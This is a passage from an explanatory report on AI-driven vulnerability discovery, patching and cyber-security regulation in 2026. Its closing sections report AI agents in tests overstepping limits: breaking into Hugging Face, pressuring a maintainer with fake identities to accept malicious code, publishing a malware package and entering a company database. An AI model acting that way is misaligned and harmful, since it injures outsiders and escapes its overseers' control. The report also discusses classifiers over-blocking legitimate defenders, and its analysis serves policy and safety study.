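Some attackers tried to exploit the flaw before the release. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that details leaked online on 20 October and that security researchers saw exploitation attempts the next day. Amazon had recorded an attempt four days before the release, which was too early for the public leak to explain, so that attacker had either obtained the details some other way or found the flaw independently.

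When two research teams report the same flaw on the same day, attackers with similar tools could probably find it too. Keeping a flaw secret while maintainers work on it is therefore less safe than it used to be. But each fix is more useful, because it is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with a US health research agency from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the competition's code, records and results. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

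The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source programs. They wrote most of them by hand, modelled on old flaws, so that a language model couldn't just reproduce a memorised answer. The systems had to examine a recent change to a program in 32 of the 48 scored tasks, and search the whole program in the other 16.

The scoring rewarded work that would save a maintainer time. A correct fix earned three to six points, while an input that proved the flaw existed earned one or two. Later submissions earned fewer points, and systems that submitted many wrong answers lost part of their score.

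Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws found. The systems fixed 80% of the flaws they found. Because the totals combine all seven systems, they are an upper limit for any single one.

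The systems submitted fixes in 45 minutes on average and cost about $152 per task, including tasks that produced no working fix. The cost excludes the two years that teams spent building their systems.

The planted flaws were not exceptionally hard to find. Zhang and colleagues showed that fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail) could find 34 of the 63 without a language model. They also gave Claude Code an input that triggered each flaw and asked it to write fixes. It correctly fixed 33 flaws at a total model cost of $119.53, or $3.62 each. Checking its work took one person-week. At $50 an hour, that 40-hour week would cost $2,000, about 17 times as much as the model.

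That checking is necessary because automated fixes can be wrong. Most finalists got at least 75% of their fixes right, but the third-placed team got 32% right and the fourth-placed team 23%.

Reliability affected the ranking more than skill at finding flaws did. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 393 points against 219 for the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues think that one program, which needed about a terabyte of disk space, probably disabled the systems in second and third place. The systems may therefore have been able to find some of the flaws they missed.

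After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $10,000 per project to use their systems on important real software, and tracked how they worked with the maintainers. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 software packages, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Counting fixes separately from flaws

By 2026, AI developers were running such searches on a much larger scale. Google uses one agent, Big Sleep, to detect vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, to fix them automatically. Google cites both as proof that AI can be a powerful tool for defenders, but does not say in its announcement how many flaws they have found or fixed.

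In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first weeks the organisations and Anthropic found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Several of the organisations said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

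Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Experts, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them by 22 May. They confirmed 91% as real flaws but only 62% as high or critical, so the model was better at recognising flaws than at rating their severity.

The numbers shrink at each later step.

| Search | Flaws | Fixes written | Installed by users |
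|---|---:|---:|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 found | 43 | not applicable |
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws found during the final | 18 found | 11 | not reported |
| Mythos Preview, high or critical flaws in open-source projects | 530 reported to maintainers | 75 | not reported |
| Mythos Preview, flaws in the Firefox 150 browser | 271 found | 271 | not reported |

By 22 May, only 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were known to be fixed. This understates how many maintainers would eventually fix, because many had received their reports only recently and some fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to fix on average, but if that average covers only finished fixes, it leaves out the slowest ones.

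Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed all the flaws counted in the table. Other companies used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who hear about the flaw from someone else. AI helps most where the same organisation finds the flaw, owns the code and pays the people who repair it.

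No one has published how many systems have installed the fixes from these searches, which determines how many an attacker can still enter. A fix to a browser that updates itself may reach most users within days, but a fix to a library used in thousands of other products reaches users only after each manufacturer releases an update and each customer installs it.

### The burden on maintainers

Anyone can now ask a model to look for flaws and send maintainers the result. From July to mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Not all 106 were mistakes, since some duplicated reports already in the queue and others described ordinary bugs that the team could still use to make PHP more robust.

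Daubois writes that ruling out a crash nobody can reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw. Bad reports therefore delay good ones. A team with time to check 16 reports a week will confirm eight flaws if half of the reports are sound, but only two if one in eight is sound. If 40 reports arrive each week, the backlog will grow by 24 a week, and a serious flaw may wait in it for months.

Maintainers use AI to help them handle reports of flaws. The PHP team has access to Daybreak Red, an OpenAI service for approved defenders, which tests whether a reported flaw has the claimed effect and groups reports that share a cause. A person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every fix. Funding limits how many people can do this work. Whittaker notes that reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while its number of contributors stays about the same.

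Some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Slower reporting gives them time to write careful fixes, but it also leaves known flaws unfixed for longer. On 22 May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws. Paying for more maintainers, or sending a tested fix with each report, would ease this trade-off more than changing the pace of reporting.

### The NCSC's "patch wave"

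Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warns in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* that organisations will also face a flood of fixes to install. Software makers and users have built up technical debt, a backlog of problems left by putting short-term gains ahead of resilience. Whitehouse argues that skilled people with AI can now exploit this backlog at scale. The agency therefore expects a "forced correction", in which makers release fixes for many old flaws in a short time, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

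Events in autumn 2026 fit that forecast. Within a month of the PHP release, Oracle fixed a critical flaw in Java, another widely used language. Calif had found the flaw with the help of AI. PHP then released fixes for seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix in October, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

The NCSC wants organisations to install updates by default. It recommends automatic updates, including for devices with built-in software, and hot patching, which updates a program without stopping it. According to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, organisations that can't update everything should start with systems at the edge of their network and critical security equipment, and move faster when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Organisations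 should also plan for the extra updates their suppliers will send.

A patch wave doesn't protect equipment whose maker has stopped issuing updates, and may put it at greater risk. Old and new versions of a product often share code, so a fix for the new version can show attackers a flaw that remains unpatched in the old one. The NCSC tells owners to replace such equipment or bring it back into support, especially if outsiders can reach it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

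Replacing a machine that controls a factory or a hospital scanner can take years. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems while AI keeps finding serious flaws in them. Isolating such a machine lowers the risk in the meantime but doesn't remove the flaw.

### Fixes that break systems

A fix changes working software, so it can break something else. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that carries classified information went down at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patching after the October PHP alert, saying the patching had caused some systems to "not come back up". CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who gave the same cause.

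The evidence that patches caused other outages that month is weaker. A spokesperson for US senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to failures at banks, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug but did not say whether a security fix had introduced it. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix but did not say what the fix was for. It said AI had not caused the problem. Nobody has publicly tied the failure that grounded US flights on 13 November to patching.

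More updates will cause more outages even if each update is as safe as before. If one update in 200 breaks something important, an organisation that installs 20 a month can expect an outage about every ten months. At 100 a month, it can expect one every two months. Less testing makes outages even more likely. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit flaws as soon as they are known.

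Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called the November outages a failure of implementation because the person approving a fix sees the recommendation but not the other systems it affects. Steinhauer disagreed and compared patching to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. Shah's objection is stronger where an organisation could have tried the fix on a few machines first, which isn't possible with a single irreplaceable server. An organisation with 10,000 similar computers can update 100 first and wait a few hours. This delays protection only slightly and may catch an update that stops machines from restarting.

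Avoiding outages also costs money and can mean taking services offline. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Mythos had exposed. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of their own websites offline on the day of the PHP release.

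### Head start or lasting advantage

Restricted access gives defenders time, but how much it helps depends on how much of the work they finish before others have similar models. Suppose defenders found a flaw on the day they got a new model and took 71 days to release a fix, as PHP did. With open-weight models four to seven months behind, owners would have between about 50 and 140 days to install the fix before one of those models could find the same flaw. An automatically updated phone would easily get the fix in time, many office servers might, and an unsupported router would never get it. This estimate assumes that attackers have no other way to find the flaw, which was apparently not true of PHP.

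A fix that reaches every copy of a program in time is a lasting gain, because no later model can exploit that flaw. Checking code before release is even better, since customers then have nothing to install. AI seems well suited to such checks. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed in tests by Zhang and colleagues, and 15 of those were in tasks that pointed the systems to a recent change. Software makers can also prevent whole categories of flaw. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC has renewed its appeal for memory safety, which rules out many common errors in how programs handle memory, and for containment, which limits what an attacker can do with any remaining flaw.

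Steinhauer hopes that the number of discoveries will peak and then fall as makers repair the underlying problems. That could happen if a program changes little and each search finds most of the remaining flaws. So far, stronger models have kept finding flaws that earlier searches missed. Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. PHP's maintainers had scanned their code with Mythos earlier in 2026, yet the full danger of the 2024 flaw became clear only in August. Defenders would therefore need early access to each new generation of models and enough people to repair the flaws each one finds.

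## What can AI developers and governments do?

AI developers can make it harder to misuse the models they run themselves, but most of their safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model. The EU imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models. The US government relies mainly on voluntary commitments, and the UK has put off its own law.

### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal login credentials. The intent behind many requests is unclear. For example, an authorised tester and an intruder may both ask whether a flaw is exploitable.

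A classifier here is a model that sorts requests into acceptable and suspicious ones and can trigger a block. According to an early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone can use the company's general models to review code, fix known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. But classifiers may interrupt ordinary defensive tasks such as analysing malware or checking whether an exploit works. OpenAI also acknowledges that its safeguards may affect legitimate security work while it adjusts them.

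Even an accurate classifier blocks many defenders if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that refusals and filters work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when the harm comes from a long series of actions that may each look harmless. Most intrusions involve such a series.

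The attacks that criminals and spies carried out with Claude show that both safeguards can fail. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in its programme documents what share of attempted misuse its safeguards stop, or how often they block defenders by mistake.

### Monitoring, bans and threat reports

Developers can also look for patterns across an account's activity and ban the user. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts shows that such bans happen regularly, but not how many attacks they prevented. A banned user may open a new account, use a stolen key or switch to another company's model.

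Monitoring requires records of what customers do. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its programme for security professionals, with exceptions for some organisations. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may limit access to its less restricted models where it can't see how people use them. Letting a developer keep these records is a drawback for a security team that investigates breaches, because the files it examines may be confidential. Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control.

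Threat reports let other companies learn from what one developer has seen. In February 2026, Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* described attackers using AI for research, phishing and malware. Google said it had disabled the associated accounts and strengthened its Gemini models against misuse. The effect of such reports is hard to measure because prevented attacks usually leave no trace.

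Developers have to choose how much detail to publish about attacks. If Anthropic had included the traces that Beaumont wanted in its 2025 espionage report, the attackers would also have learned what to change. Anthropic shared them privately instead, which avoids this problem but leaves out most of the organisations at risk.

### Verified access for security professionals

Verified access allows people who prove their identity to use a model with fewer restrictions. In April 2026, OpenAI began expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most trusted users could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse software without its source code.

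OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted to rely on objective criteria and automated identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach at the time. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced a single level of access with three.

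| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

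Individuals need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants must also confirm that they run background checks and show evidence of their work, such as a recognised testing accreditation. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, attacks that overload a service, mass destruction of data and physical damage at every level.

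From 15 December 2026, even the lowest level requires phishing-resistant logins and bans long-lived keys for programs. These rules matter because several of the attackers Anthropic caught in 2026 had stolen keys to AI services, and a key to a less restricted model would be more useful to them.

The checks slow legitimate work. Anthropic says that heavy demand has pushed Red Team reviews beyond the two-week target, and that approved users may still have requests blocked. A security firm also needs separate approval for each service it provides to clients, and can't yet offer a product that lets customers give the model their own instructions. This limits the help available to small organisations, which often depend on such firms. Some applicants may not qualify. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations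 that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief US that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI", while defenders had been using AI with weaker reasoning. ArmorCode has since received verified access, so his complaint is partly an argument for programmes like Anthropic's.

The evidence that capable models help defenders is stronger than the evidence that verification keeps attackers out. OpenAI says Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, has contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities. An identity check can't show what someone intends to do, but it makes a person who misuses the model easier to trace.

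### Delayed and restricted release

A developer can also hold back a model, or give it only to selected defenders at first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* names Amazon, Apple and Google among the companies that got early access. Starting with these companies makes sense because a fix from one of them can protect a very large number of users. But a hospital's IT staff couldn't use the model to check their own systems.

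Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox are the clearest measured benefit. In the cases it published in September 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models. This is consistent with the restrictions working, but it could also be because fewer people could use those models or because Anthropic missed some misuse.

Developers mostly decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough. In April, OpenAI judged that its existing kinds of safeguard were enough for broad release of its current models. It expected the same to be true of its next, more powerful models, but expected later ones to need more extensive defences. Seven months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as "Critical" for cyber security. Outside testing offers some check on these judgements. OpenAI gave AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test the model's capabilities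 and safeguards.

### What can work for open-weight models?

AISI points out that classifiers, monitoring and bans work only if the developer controls access to the model, because requests to a privately run copy never reach the developer. The remaining safeguard for such copies is refusal training, which users can often undo.

An open release cannot be undone, so most proposals concern what a developer does beforehand. One is to filter the training data so that the model doesn't learn dangerous abilities, or to remove those abilities after training, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is difficult for cyber security because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit.

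Another proposal is to demand more evidence of safety before an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommends stronger safeguards for such releases. A developer could also offer the model only as a hosted service at first, and publish the weights after seeing how people misuse it.

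Companies that host open-weight models for others can screen requests and ban users too. If all of them did, this would stop attackers who don't have suitable hardware of their own. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding on developers anywhere who offer models in the EU. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

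Developers of AI models with systemic risk must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and reduce those risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The same duties apply if the models are open-weight.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Under the code, every developer of such a model must assess four risks, including cyber offence. Developers must test the model as part of an agent with tools, not just as a chatbot. They must also leave a safety margin for what their tests might have missed, and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable.

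Gardhouse and colleagues consider the code much more thorough on misuse than the Act. But they point out that the code requires outside evaluations only at set intervals, and these may not catch misuse that develops gradually. They also find that the Act requires little of deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, even though deployers choose which tools and permissions an agent gets. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

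### Voluntary commitments in the United States

An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The test sets the threshold at which a model falls under a voluntary framework (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Companies can submit these models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). The order states that it creates no licence or approval requirement (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

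The executive order is stricter with intruders than with developers. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. These prosecutions rely on existing criminal law, which applies to everyone in the country but is hard to enforce against criminals abroad.

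On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

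| What each company agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

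The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that nobody audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the objection is still a good one, because a company could hire a lenient auditor if nobody checks auditors.

The promised controls are only partly relevant to misuse. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes an agent that breaks into a system nobody told it to attack, but does not clearly cover one that breaks in because a customer told it to.

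The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. California and New York already have laws on the most advanced models, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but a draft federal bill from mid-2026 would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to hold a developer responsible under laws that weren't written for AI. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning activity that harms or endangers the community.

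The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the break-in only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to impose penalties and order OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified.

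No court has ruled on these allegations. A ruling for the state could push other developers to contain and monitor their tests better. It would be less relevant to misuse, because no customer aimed the agents at Hugging Face.

### The UK's postponed bill

The UK has no law specific to the most advanced AI models. AISI can test them before release only because developers agree. The House of Commons committee objected that this arrangement doesn't guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of power to stop a release.

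The UK government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It hopes to reach one in 2027, when the UK chairs the G20 group of major economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the planned agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for incident reporting and independent safety checks.

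On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports an interview in which he said he opposed it because Britain could lose access to models developed overseas if it acted alone. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) covers the same interview.

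The government may gain some powers through a different law. In October, the AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services from new threats (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). That month, the government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Ministers could then test a model when they saw a reason to, without requiring every model to pass a test. A foreign developer that objected to mandatory testing might also object to this power.

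The table compares the rules and proposals.

| Measure | Binding on developers? | Covers deliberate cyber misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | Yes | Yes, as a risk to assess and reduce |
| EU code of practice | No, but it offers a way to comply with the Act | Yes, by name |
| US order of June 2026 | No | Yes, through voluntary tests and prosecutions |
| White House Accord | No | Only indirectly |
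| California's suit | Not unless the state wins or OpenAI settles | No, it concerns unsafe testing |
| UK bill on advanced AI | Not yet introduced | Undecided |

### Who is best placed to act?

An AI developer can stop an attacker from misusing its model against thousands of victims. Gardhouse and colleagues think developers have far more influence over misuse than deployers, because developers decide when to release an ability, who can use it and what safeguards come with it. But a developer often can't tell whether a user has permission to test a particular system.

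Deployers know what their own agents are for, so they are well placed to limit those agents' access and notice if someone hijacks one, but they can do nothing about an attacker's agent. Software makers can remove a flaw for every customer at once, whichever model an attacker uses. The victim knows its own network best and is the only one who can disconnect a forgotten server, but may have no security staff.

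A common principle is to give responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a product with 10,000 business customers has a flaw, and each customer has a 1% chance of losing $50,000 because of it. The total expected loss is $5 million. The maker could fix the flaw for $200,000, or the customers could each spend $300 on protection, for a total of $3 million. The maker should fix it, but has little financial reason to if only the customers bear the losses.

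Software makers should prevent and repair flaws, AI developers should restrict dangerous abilities on models they host, and owners of computer systems should install fixes and remove systems they don't need.

### Liability

Liability would make companies pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented. California argues in its complaint that businesses and the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The same reasoning applies to a software maker that sells a firewall with insecure default settings. Gardhouse and colleagues cite US experience suggesting that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users.

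It is harder to hold model developers liable for misuse, because a criminal chose to attack and the model may have been one tool among several. The FortiGate attacker used at least two commercial models and many ordinary scripts, so it would be hard to prove which company's model the attack depended on.

If developers were liable for every misuse of their models, they would also have a reason to block more security work. They would pay for an attack that their model helped with, but not for one that a defender failed to prevent because the developer had blocked their work. Penalising developers only for neglecting reasonable safeguards would reduce this problem, but it would still have little effect on an open-weight developer in a country where the victim can't enforce a judgment.

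### Mandatory testing

A law requiring companies to test their models would give governments information about a model before criminals can use it, including from companies reluctant to share it. It would also make companies that would otherwise skimp on testing compete on the same terms as careful ones.

Reynolds' objection is plausible for a country of the UK's size, because a developer might delay a release there instead of waiting for the tests. The EU's binding duties haven't kept Claude out of Europe, which suggests that such laws don't necessarily cut off access. But the EU is a larger market, so developers have more reason to accept its terms.

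Testing also takes time and skilled people. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and needed five months to build Zero Energy. A law that required tests without paying for testers could lead to long delays or superficial checks. A model that passes a test can become more dangerous later, when someone connects it to better tools.

### Incident reporting

The public learns about most incidents only if a company or a victim decides to disclose them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. A duty to report incidents would let governments warn other targets and check whether a failure at one company was also happening at others.

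Publishing a report immediately could expose a flaw before anyone fixes it, so companies could report to a government agency first and publish later. A company can report only what it notices, and if reports bring penalties, it may have a reason to look less carefully. A reporting law therefore needs to require monitoring too.

### Minimum software security

Minimum standards could require software makers to ship products with secure settings, provide security updates for a stated period and respond to reports of flaws. The main argument for such standards is that they work against every attacker, including one who uses an open-weight model or no AI.

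Standards place part of the burden on people who did not cause the problem. They could drive small suppliers out of the market, and volunteers who maintain free software can't take on the duties of a large company. Lawmakers could instead put those duties on the companies that build the free software into products they sell. New standards also do little for equipment already in use.

### Lost defence and displaced misuse

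Restrictions on AI models can do more harm than good if they stop many defenders but few attackers. Criminals may switch to open-weight models while a hospital that follows its supplier's terms waits for approval to use a restricted one. The NCSC has already found attackers using cheap open models and buying access to commercial ones through resellers.

Safeguards on one model can reduce breaches even if most of the attackers they block switch to another. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a closed model and 10% of them succeed, causing 100 breaches. New safeguards then block 800 of the attackers, of whom 200 give up and 600 switch to a weaker model, where they succeed half as often. The 200 attackers still using the closed model cause 20 breaches and the 600 who switched cause 30, so the total falls by half, to 50.

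The benefit of restrictions shrinks as open-weight models improve. If the 600 did as well with their new model as with the old one, there would be 80 breaches. Any harm the restrictions do to defence would offset the remaining benefit, so a restriction that blocks defenders becomes harder to justify once attackers can download an equivalent model.

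## Should researchers build and publish offensive agents?

Researchers can build an offensive agent without publishing it, and the case for building is stronger than the case for publishing. Defenders need to know what such agents can do, and they can test them in a closed network. Publishing a complete agent also helps some defenders, but attackers adopted one free framework within weeks, and its author could not withdraw it.

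### The case for building them

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) base their argument on the cost of labour. Skilled intruders are scarce, so they have mostly saved tailored attacks for valuable targets and used generic tools on everyone else. Agents can tailor attacks to thousands of targets and make money even if few succeed. Because safeguards fail on open-weight models, Zhuo and colleagues conclude that these attacks will happen whatever responsible developers do. They argue that defenders should therefore learn to carry out such attacks first, under controlled conditions, much as they already hire penetration testers.

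This argument works only if attacking a system reveals something that inspecting it doesn't. A scanning tool returns a list of flaws, often without showing which ones an intruder could combine to break in. An agent that breaks in shows a combination that works, at least on that network. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on capability, because the agent can certainly do at least that much. The agent may not do as well in a different setting, and a failed attack proves much less than a successful one.

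Zhuo and colleagues want better benchmarks, because those available in early 2026 left out some stages of an attack, such as chaining several exploits together. They also want agents that learn from practice in cyber ranges, where the reward is easy to define because an exploit either works or doesn't. In February 2026, they called zero-day discovery by trained agents "underexplored". Since Claude Mythos Preview, AI companies have built much of what they asked for, and the open question is who should use it and where.

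The paper proposes grading each version of an agent by its measured ability and keeping it inside audited copies of real systems, cut off from the internet. Developers would use its discoveries to train other agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws, and would release only those agents. This can't completely separate defence from attack, because a test that checks whether a flaw is gone may have to trigger the flaw, so it could also help an attacker against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

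### Objections to building them

Zhuo and colleagues considered the objection that attackers might find agents too unreliable to adopt. They replied that imperfect automation spreads if it is cheap enough, as phishing kits did. They turned out to be right. CISA, the US cyber security agency, reports in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that by November it had responded to numerous incidents involving agent frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Zhuo and colleagues also considered the objection that AI progress might stall before the worst risks appeared. They called it unwise to plan on that, and models have improved a great deal since.

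Good attack data is scarce and experts have to label it, but keeping a capable attacker out of criminals' hands is harder. Zhuo and colleagues suggest access controls, yet elsewhere in the paper they argue that such controls fail because restricted models can leak and other people can rebuild them. If so, their own agents could leak too. But if a guarded cyber range can hold the strongest agents, then restrictions on closed models deserve more credit than the paper gives them. A tool with a few dozen users is easier to guard than one with millions, which partly reconciles the two positions, but the paper doesn't estimate how often agents would leak from a range.

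### Accidents during tests

A test can also harm outsiders without any leak or theft. Three organisations disclosed such accidents in summer 2026.

The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI test, which led to California's lawsuit. OpenAI had switched off the usual misuse filters for the test but restricted the agents' network access. Siddik concludes that the test environment is part of the security boundary. Testers should list every tool, login and outside connection an agent has, check those connections before the run, and decide in advance who can stop the test and who will warn anyone affected.

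AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Most of these actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

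In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. No agent escaped from AISI's test environment. To measure everything the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled safeguards.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, as well as live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. It is also adding checks that each task has a permitted solution, because faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude there was none.

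Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, 15 real systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

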